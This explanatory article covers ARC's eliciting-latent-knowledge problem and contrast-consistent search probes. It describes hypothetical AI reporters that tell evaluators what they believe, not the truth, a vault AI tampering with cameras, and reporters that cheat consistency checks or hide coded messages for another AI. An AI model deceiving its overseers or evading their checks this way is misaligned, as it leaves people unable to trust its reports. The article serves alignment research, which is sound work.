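# Contrast-consistent search and ARC's eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

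## What does it mean for a language model to know something it does not say?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including on matters that people cannot check. The problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in December 2021. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method that looks inside a language model, a program built to predict text, for a signal that tracks whether a statement is true. It does not require anyone to mark which statements are true. Four researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University, including Burns and Ye, introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* in December 2022.

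Latent knowledge here means information that a model has and uses internally, whether or not its output states it. The word "knowledge" is used loosely. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no settled definition of knowledge for language models. Philosophers dispute whether the word fits. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to speak loosely of a model's beliefs but urges caution because these systems work so unlike people. He sees less need for caution as they gain abilities such as running code. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some evidence that the vocabulary is useful. Smolin and Wilder asked a model 16 differently worded questions about the same case, such as a patient who might have kidney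 disease, inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. This worked well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. The technical work mostly uses the word in a minimal sense, meaning that the information is in the model and makes some difference to what the model computes.

### Imitation and approval

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), repeated the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck.

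A language model learns by predicting how text continues, and many passages about broken mirrors go on to say that they bring bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. GPT-3 made a different kind of mistake when it gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), because it had not learned multiplication well enough and a better predictor would be more accurate. Getting better at predicting human text may instead make a model more likely to repeat the superstition about mirrors. Lin and colleagues tested models on 817 questions written to catch common misconceptions. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful, and the best model tested gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person.

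*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, describes going back to the same large model and asking whether breaking a mirror really brings bad luck. The author had not tried this but imagines the model replying that it is just a superstition. The point doesn't depend on this example. Text that asks whether a claim is true tends to continue differently from text that merely mentions a mirror, so a good predictor needs to be able to produce both continuations, and it may well represent internally which one is accurate.

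Human ratings, like imitation, can lead a model to produce false statements. After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a chat model further by having people compare answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. This encourages accuracy when raters can tell right from wrong, but when they cannot, they rate a persuasive error at least as highly as a correct answer. Burns and colleagues attribute both problems to what developers train for rather than to what models can do, so they doubt that larger models alone will solve them.

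### Hidden states, directions and probes

If the output is an unreliable guide to what the model knows, one can try reading the model's internal computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in turn, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the final list for the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. For example, after "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

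A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer. The hidden state of a sentence's last token can carry information about the whole sentence, perhaps including whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare extracting that information to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim they are considering.

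Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Suppose there were only two, with these invented values:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| A smashed mirror leaves broken glass. | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 22 + 59 = 237. | (1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| A smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

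Neither number separates the true sentences from the false ones by itself. For example, the first number is 0 for one of the true sentences and 1 for one of the false ones. But a weighted sum does separate them. The first number plus twice the second, minus 2, is above zero for both true sentences and below zero for both false ones. Researchers call the weights (1, 2) a direction. If each hidden state is plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, the weights correspond to an arrow that goes one step right for every two steps up, and the weighted sum measures how far along the arrow a point lies. Subtracting 2 only moves the dividing line.

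To turn a score *z* into a probability, one applies the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, and scores far from zero end up close to 0 or 1. The whole calculation is

*p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, θ the list of weights and *b* the constant (here −2). This is a linear probe: a small classifier that takes hidden states as input while the model itself stays fixed. Burns and colleagues used a probe of exactly this form, with θ as long as the hidden state.

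The probabilities in the last column could equally well estimate whether each sentence is true or whether an educated person would agree with it, since the two properties coincide on all four sentences. The arithmetic therefore does not establish that (1, 2) is a direction for truth.

The weights can be found by supervised or unsupervised training. In supervised training, the researcher labels each sentence "true" or "false", and a procedure such as logistic regression adjusts θ and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. In unsupervised, or label-free, training, the procedure uses only the hidden states and relies on some pattern in them. For CCS, the pattern is that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to the same question. Researchers still need labels to measure an unsupervised probe's accuracy, but not to train it. Burns and colleagues used the performance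 of a supervised probe on the same hidden states to estimate the best that any linear probe could do.

A probe also needs a baseline, which is usually the model's zero-shot answer. The researcher asks the question with no worked examples and no further training, then takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "no" 0.3, the zero-shot answer is "yes", whether or not that is correct.

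### How wide the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues devised a way to measure the gap between a model's internal information and its output. For each factual question, they gathered many candidate answers, paired each correct candidate with each incorrect one, and calculated the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. This share measures external knowledge if the scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if it uses hidden states.

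One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of eight pairs. Asking the model to judge each candidate answer raised this to five, and a supervised linear probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

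Later results make the gap between what a model knows and what it says look narrower. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them valid. The model answered YES to every one. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion outscored a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. But the margin between the model's raw scores for YES and NO, which determines its answer, already ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Valid conclusions generally got a stronger YES than invalid ones, though YES outscored NO for all of them. Changing only the threshold for how large the margin must be to count as a YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's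 AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, compared reading a model's hidden states with reading its output across 12 models. Their direction was the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, calculated from 50 labelled questions. On three tests of ordinary knowledge, it did worse than the best reading of the output in every model. On TruthfulQA, the set of misconceptions that includes the mirror, it beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 percentage points. It had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models tested.

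The gap seems widest where imitation pulls the output toward a popular error, as one would expect from the mirror example. Elsewhere, whether knowledge seems hidden depends largely on how carefully one reads the output. This objection alone doesn't refute the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared their probe with several output-based scores and asked about obscure facts with many candidate answers rather than a short list of lettered choices. But when Villuri and colleagues tested answers that models wrote themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. Those answers were written-out logical conclusions, and the result may not hold for one-word factual answers. All three sets of experiments used models less than a tenth the size of the largest GPT-3.

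A successful probe also tests only half of the definition of latent knowledge. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state. This does not establish that the model uses the information, which may not concern truth either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. They report a class of false answers whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detection methods miss them.

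### Where the labels run out

The comparisons above were possible because the researchers had the right answers. The harder case is a model that knows more than the people who judge it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that steers with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives both feeds in full, but the scanner's output is a cloud of points that no person can interpret. The drone's system may therefore have a far better idea than the operator of what is in front of the drone, and the operator cannot tell whether the system's description of an object is correct.

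Training a model to answer easy questions correctly may not make it answer harder ones correctly. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge computer code. Suppose a human engineer labels each snippet as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The model can fit the labels perfectly either by working out whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. These two policies agree on every training example but differ later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the model's help would be most useful.

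Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If the engineer passes one faulty snippet and the model can tell, "report whether the code is correct" doesn't fit all the data, but "report what the engineer thinks" does. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of each point. If the evaluator makes errors that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, because a model that imitates the evaluator well would get the same feedback as an honest one.

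A supervised probe has the same problem, since its labels come from the same people. More labels of the same kind do not help, because human evaluators would often answer the questions that matter incorrectly, as Christiano and colleagues observe of their own example.

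## What did ARC's eliciting-latent-knowledge problem ask for?

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. They work in combinations too complicated for a person to manage, so an AI runs them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good. The AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage they would approve of, and carries it out.

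People approve plans based on predicted camera footage, which can look perfect even when the diamond is gone. A plan that leaves a fake on the pedestal, or puts a picture of the room in front of the camera, can look as good to them as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know the difference, because it could hardly predict what a hijacked camera will show without accounting for the hijacking. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too. The researchers also thought it dangerous to need more and more sensors just to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

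ARC's alternative is to add a reporter to the model. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. With an honest reporter, people could reject every plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't know how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

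A direct translator converts one into the other. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond, checks which of the person's options that point falls under, and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage. It works out what a person would conclude from watching it and gives that as the answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the two reporters would respond as follows:

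| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it behind a convincing picture of the room | No | Yes | No |

Training can use only cases that people can label, and on those the two reporters give identical answers. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, as they did with the engineer who checked code, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside because the problem is already hard without them.

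### The builder and the breaker

ARC worked on the problem by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which that training could produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the breaker's case is impossible or propose another way to train the reporter.

The breaker's counterexample must be a case where the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake would count, but a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years would not, because it is unclear when the diamond stops being the same diamond.

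Under this worst-case standard, one coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats a proposal. For instance, a proposal has to work for a neural network that reasons like a tidy Bayes net, because a real network might reason that way about some things, even though nobody expects it to be one. Christiano and colleagues chose the standard because they feared that methods suited to present systems could fail soon after AI became smarter than people, with little time to find others. It also let them test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. But a counterexample is no evidence about how often trained models would actually go wrong, and they accepted that training on easy questions might turn out to be enough in practice.

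A solution must also add only a small amount to the computation needed to train the system without a reporter. This matters for the first thing a builder might try, which is better data. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. If there are a hundred ways to hack the camera, the people watching may not think of the one the operator chose, so a reporter that imitates them will get some answers wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a very thorough person who checks all hundred. That reporter would fail only when an attack relied on something no human knows, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

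AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but perhaps not efficiently enough. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this last difficulty an ontology mismatch, and they concentrated on it.

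### Making dishonesty expensive

The training data cannot separate the two reporters if both answer every training question correctly. The builder can then try adding a penalty to the loss that depends on how the reporter works, so that training favors the direct translator.

One candidate solution is to penalize complexity. This could favor a direct translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, over a human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. The counterexample is a very large predictor, because the definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as the fields beneath them, even "how many people are in the room" could take a very long definition.

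A penalty on computation time runs into the same problem, because a direct translator may have to consult an enormous number of variables to answer one question. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty, since a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, which includes most of the hard reasoning, whereas a human simulator has to do its own reasoning from the footage. To defeat the penalty, the breaker must assume that the training questions never make that reasoning very hard. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would make it hard enough.

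Another strategy uses the order of the predictor's computation, which produces the predicted footage last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator also needs to know whether the footage will reveal the theft. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for all the computation behind the values it uses, which discourages dependence on "downstream" variables. The breaker responds with a robber who rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still uncertain. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is will often finish sooner than an honest one, and it will miss the theft.

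The last penalty in this group applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator relies on how one predictor represents things such as diamonds, so its answers would become gibberish if that representation changed. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. But it could avoid the penalty by including a test that makes it output nonsense whenever the predictor is not the expected one, so that it works with exactly one predictor. The test requires a description of the predictor, which can be short even when the predictor is huge, just as a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms.

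### Checking answers against each other

Christiano and colleagues found it harder to defeat a penalty on inconsistent answers. A human simulator gives whatever answer would be most convincing in each situation taken separately. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but it is obvious on camera in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious, even though each answer is believable by itself.

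In computer science, a questioner with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Neither witness knows what the other was asked, so giving consistent false answers can be very hard. If a reporter likewise does not know which other situations people will compare its answer with, honesty might be the easiest policy.

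Inconsistencies can be subtler than this. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans also have a feature that seems harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this feature can corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% for these plans. People notice the feature but don't know that it can affect the camera, so they still put the chance at 1%. As a result, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe under these plans, while people would give it about 2%.

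The reporters explain that half differently:

| For plans with the feature | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance that the vault stops the thief | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both, if the two were unrelated | about 6% | about 0.5% |
| Chance of both, according to the reporter | under 1% | about 0.5% |

To a person, tampering and a successful defence explain a safe-looking diamond equally well, and either is enough. A human simulator therefore splits the 50% evenly between them and almost never reports both at once. Over many cases, its answers make it look as if tampering prevents the vault from stopping thieves, a connection that doesn't appear in the direct translator's answers. To apply the penalty, one would run the reporter on many random inputs, count how often each combination of answers comes up, and have a person rate how plausible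 the pattern is.

The example may not generalise as far as Christiano and colleagues thought. They claimed that the human simulator would show the stronger negative correlation whenever a feature made the diamond look safe more often than people expected. A reader questioned this in a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, because the human simulator's answers do not depend on how closely the predictor links the two events. If the vault could never tamper and stop the thief in the same plan, an honest reporter would also show a strong negative correlation, so it would incur the penalty despite answering correctly.

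Even a sound check is useful only if a dishonest reporter cannot pass it easily. Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency checks would "determine the truth all on their own". They reasoned that more than one consistent story usually fits the same evidence, and that people choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. This seems right, at least for simple checks. A check like the one CCS relies on, which requires opposite answers to "is the diamond there?" and "is the diamond gone?", would not expose a human simulator, because a person fooled by the footage would also give opposite answers.

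ARC sketched how a reporter could cheat the correlation check. The reporter starts with the answers a person would give. It looks for pairs of answers that people would find suspiciously correlated, then shifts its answers just enough to cancel the correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage. To shift them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. It could get this by running the predictor many times, but that might take more computation than honest translation. So the breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size can find the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. This model might be twice as large as the human one, when the predictor is a trillion times as large.

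That last step is the weakest. A model only twice the size of the human one would surely miss many things that the predictor understands, and the reporter would fail any check that involved them. The breaker can answer that the reporter doesn't need a perfect record. The errors that produce the most suspicious correlations may also be the easiest to find, and the computation saved could outweigh the penalty for a few failed checks. Whether it does depends on how large the penalty is and which checks people apply, and the 2021 argument settles neither. Christiano and colleagues called the argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might well give honest translation a large computational advantage. They had no general method for devising checks, but if they had to protect a powerful system at short notice, they would use the strongest ones they could devise,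 train a variety of reporters, and treat a warning from any one of them as reason to reject a plan.

### The prize and the odds

In early 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample published so far, even if it did not solve the problem. The top prize, $50,000, was for a promising new idea or a proposal that took a new idea to break. The rules listed nine awkward features that a predictor and its situation might have, and a proposal had to work when all nine held at once. An entrant could also argue that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

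ARC received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Some perspectives and counterexamples were new to ARC, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

Sixteen of the winning entrants, each an individual or small team, proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task. They hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. But a reporter could pass information to the other AI in code through its choice of words, so entrants restricted the wording and added consistency checks. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could still hide a code in its answers about things people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

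The entrants had all read the same problem statement, with its worked examples of penalties and counterexamples, and were trying to overcome the same obstacles. Their similar proposals are therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than they would otherwise be, though they do show how readily a shared framing leads people to similar ideas.

One of the less common ideas came from Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a robber slides a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames. The world changes only slightly between attempts, and so do a direct translator's answers, but a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Marks therefore proposed penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. ARC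 replied that a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter's answers would then have to jump too.

Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and 25% that progress within a year would substantially change the outlook. The other two authors did not necessarily share these estimates. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box", meaning that the training loss should depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The most likely exception it could think of was making the loss hard to game, for instance with consistency checks.

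### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a theorem on the limits of feedback on behaviour that supports ARC's suspicion about data. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network like a Bayes net with added nodes for the AI's decisions and for the reward that training aims to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI has that variable's value when it answers. In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the temperature in the reports, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The developers cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

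Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the AI's model of the world, whether or not it is true. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but wrong. They prove that for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same. Developers could then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always tell which answers were true.

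The impossibility theorem concerns what happens when they cannot. Let *D* be the AI's answer, *Y* the true answer and *E* the answer that the evaluator believes. In simplified form, there are two goals that the AI might learn:

- *U* = 1 if *D* = *Y*, and 0 otherwise (give the true answer)
- *U*′ = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise (give the evaluator's answer)

If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, *E* always equals *Y* during training, so an AI that pursues *U*′ is a perfect performer there and goes wrong only where the evaluator would. A training method that might return any perfect performer might therefore return this AI. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

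The proof is short, and the underlying observation was already in the 2021 report. The theorem makes the assumptions precise, and one of them makes the result stronger than it first appears. Most of ARC's counterexamples depend on a predictor whose concepts differ from ours, but Friedl and colleagues show that the ambiguity remains even when the AI and its developers share the same variables. An AI that thought entirely in human terms could still learn to say what its evaluators believe.

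The theorem also assumes that the training method does not favour any of the AIs that perform perfectly in training, so it shows only that a dishonest one is possible, not how likely it is. Real training may well favour some of these AIs over others, and ARC's penalties were attempts to make it favour the honest ones. Reading a model's internal states can also give a developer grounds for choosing, because two models may give the same answers throughout training but compute them differently. The theorem does not apply to a method that makes such a choice, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, as a direction for future work.

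A method that escapes the theorem can still fail. In Christiano and colleagues' simplest case, one neuron in the predictor represents whether the diamond is in the room, and people just look at that neuron. Even then, they might mistakenly pick a neuron that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond", though the neuron's connections to other neurons could help rule that out. In the hard cases, "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internal values. A flexible enough tool could then construct the pattern researchers hoped to find, whether or not the predictor used it. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it can find a concept only if a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state can express it.

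## How does contrast-consistent search find a truth-like direction without labels?

CCS searches a model's hidden states for a weighted sum that behaves like truth. It takes a list of questions with two possible answers each and produces a linear probe that can answer new ones. Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues use the rule that the probability of "yes" should be one minus the probability of "no". They expected few other features of a language model to satisfy this rule.

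The method can work only if the model can evaluate whether a text is true and actually does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when both conditions hold.

### Writing out both answers

The first step is to write each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, form a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, even if nobody knows which.

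The answers can be any two that exclude each other, not just "yes" and "no". For a film review, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." was positive or negative, and ended one half of the pair with "positive" and the other with "negative". For news articles on one of four topics, they offered the right topic and a wrong one, in random order, as choice 1 and choice 2. Writing that question requires a label, but CCS gets no information about which choice is right. It doesn't matter which half counts as *x*⁺, and in some of the film-review prompts it is the one that ends with "negative".

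The language model processes the two halves separately, and the researcher records the hidden state of each half's last token, usually from the last layer. Some of the models in the 2022 experiments have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. When Burns and colleagues took hidden states from the encoder, they had to give it the proposed answer along with the question, because otherwise the two halves would have had identical hidden states.

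### Subtracting the average

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth, and the last word is probably easier to detect. A probe that detected only the last word could give every "yes" text a score near 1 and every "no" text a score near 0. These scores would satisfy the rule, but the probe would answer "yes" to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues calculate the average hidden state of all the "yes" texts, μ⁺, and subtract it from each of them. They do the same for the "no" texts with their own average, μ⁻. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, that the first depended only on the last word, and that the second depended only on whether the text was true:

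| Text | Hidden state | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the subtraction, a probe with the weights (1, 0) gives both "yes" texts a score of 0.993 and both "no" texts 0.007. The "yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "no" texts average (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's average makes the first number zero for every text, so only the second number can separate them.

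Real hidden states are not this tidy, but part of the result holds for any linear probe. After the subtraction, the weighted sums average zero among the "yes" texts and among the "no" texts. The "yes" texts therefore cannot all score higher than their "no" counterparts, so no linear probe can classify every training question as "yes". Burns and colleagues also rescaled the hidden states, but the method does not depend on rescaling.

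Subtracting the averages removes only features that depend on the last word alone. As the Alignment Forum post *Discussion* explains, it leaves features that combine the last word with something else in the text. Removing all of those would also remove truth. For example, "The sentiment of this review is positive" is true of a positive review and false of a negative one, and the reverse holds when the last word is "negative", so whether the text is true depends on both the review and the last word.

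The subtraction can also remove some of the signal CCS needs. If the right answer to every question were "yes", every "yes" text in the example would have 1 as its second number, and subtracting the average would leave 0. If nine answers in ten were "yes", the average would be 0.8, so a true "yes" text would end up with 0.2 and a false one with −1.8. True texts would still have higher numbers than false ones, but a probe with modest weights would score most of the texts close to 0.5.

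*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that a training set with unbalanced right answers can stop the method from working. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the right answers in every dataset, but someone who doesn't have the answers cannot easily check that they are balanced.

### The two losses

The probe has the form described earlier, *p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*), where *h* is now the hidden state after the subtraction. It applies the same weights and the same constant to both halves of a pair. Training adjusts them to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

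consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller score, so it is zero when at least one of them is zero. Here is what some pairs of scores cost:

| Score for *x*⁺ | Score for *x*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
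| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. A probe whose weights and constant are all zero gives every text a score of 0.5, which makes the consistency loss zero without favoring either answer to any question. A probe with a very negative constant gives every text a score near 0, which makes the confidence loss almost zero but rates both answers to every question as false. The sum of the two losses is close to zero only if one text in each pair scores near 1 and the other near 0.

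The confidence loss is slightly lopsided because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that if a probe had to give every text the same score *p*, the total loss would be *p*² + (2*p* − 1)², which is lowest at 0.4 rather than 0.5. They saw no reason to want this bias, so in their experiments they replaced the smaller of the two scores with the smallest of four numbers: the two scores and one minus each of them.

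Training starts from random weights and makes 1,000 passes through the pairs. Burns and colleagues did this ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels. Repeating the training takes little compute because only the probe is trained, and it helps because different starting weights can produce quite different probes. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained 30 probes on each of nine datasets. On some datasets all 30 were about equally accurate, but on one their accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

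### Why confidence matters more than it seems to

Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence loss to rule out the solution where every score is 0.5. To test whether it does anything else, Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, leaving out either the consistency loss or the confidence loss. Probes trained without the consistency loss were nearly as accurate as ordinary CCS probes, but those trained without the confidence loss were much less accurate.

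Confidence alone worked even though a probe can satisfy it by scoring every text near zero. Schouten and Bloem's probes could not do this because they had no constant *b*. Their weighted sums therefore averaged zero and could not all be very negative.

They then tried to rule out the 0.5 solution in other ways, while training on the consistency loss alone. They fixed the length of the list of weights so that the weights could not shrink to zero, and they discarded directions along which the training data did not vary. The probes stayed inaccurate. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to directions along which the hidden states vary only a little. All the scores are then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whether or not the probe treats the two statements as opposites. With weights of a fixed length, confident scores are possible only along directions where the hidden states vary a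 lot.

On this account, the consistency loss is informative only if the scores are large, because scores near zero satisfy it trivially. The confidence loss makes them large, but it also biases CCS toward high-variance directions, whether or not any of them tracks truth.

### Answering a question

To answer a new question, the researcher builds its contrast pair, subtracts the averages and scores both halves. The score for *x*⁺ and one minus the score for *x*⁻ should both be the probability of "yes". Training only encourages them to agree, so CCS takes their average:

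½[*p*(*x*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the average is ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as "yes" if high scores mean "true".

The average is above 0.5 exactly when *p*(*x*⁺) is greater than *p*(*x*⁻). The sigmoid preserves order and the constant *b* is the same for both halves, so the answer depends only on whether the projected difference between the two hidden states, θ · (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻), is positive. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a comparison of probes that uses this difference directly as the truth score.

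The averages to subtract must suit the questions being tested. When Burns and colleagues tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, they calculated new averages for that dataset. This needs no labels, but it needs a batch of questions, because with a single question each half of the contrast pair would be its own average and the subtraction would leave only zeros.

### Which end means "true"?

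The last two rows of the table of losses, with scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both have a loss of 0.01, though the first pair means "yes" and the second means "no". Multiplying every weight and the constant by −1 turns each score *p* into 1 − *p*, which swaps the two rows. In the example with cats, the weights (0, 5) give high scores to the true texts, and the weights (0, −5) give equally high scores to the false ones, with the same loss.

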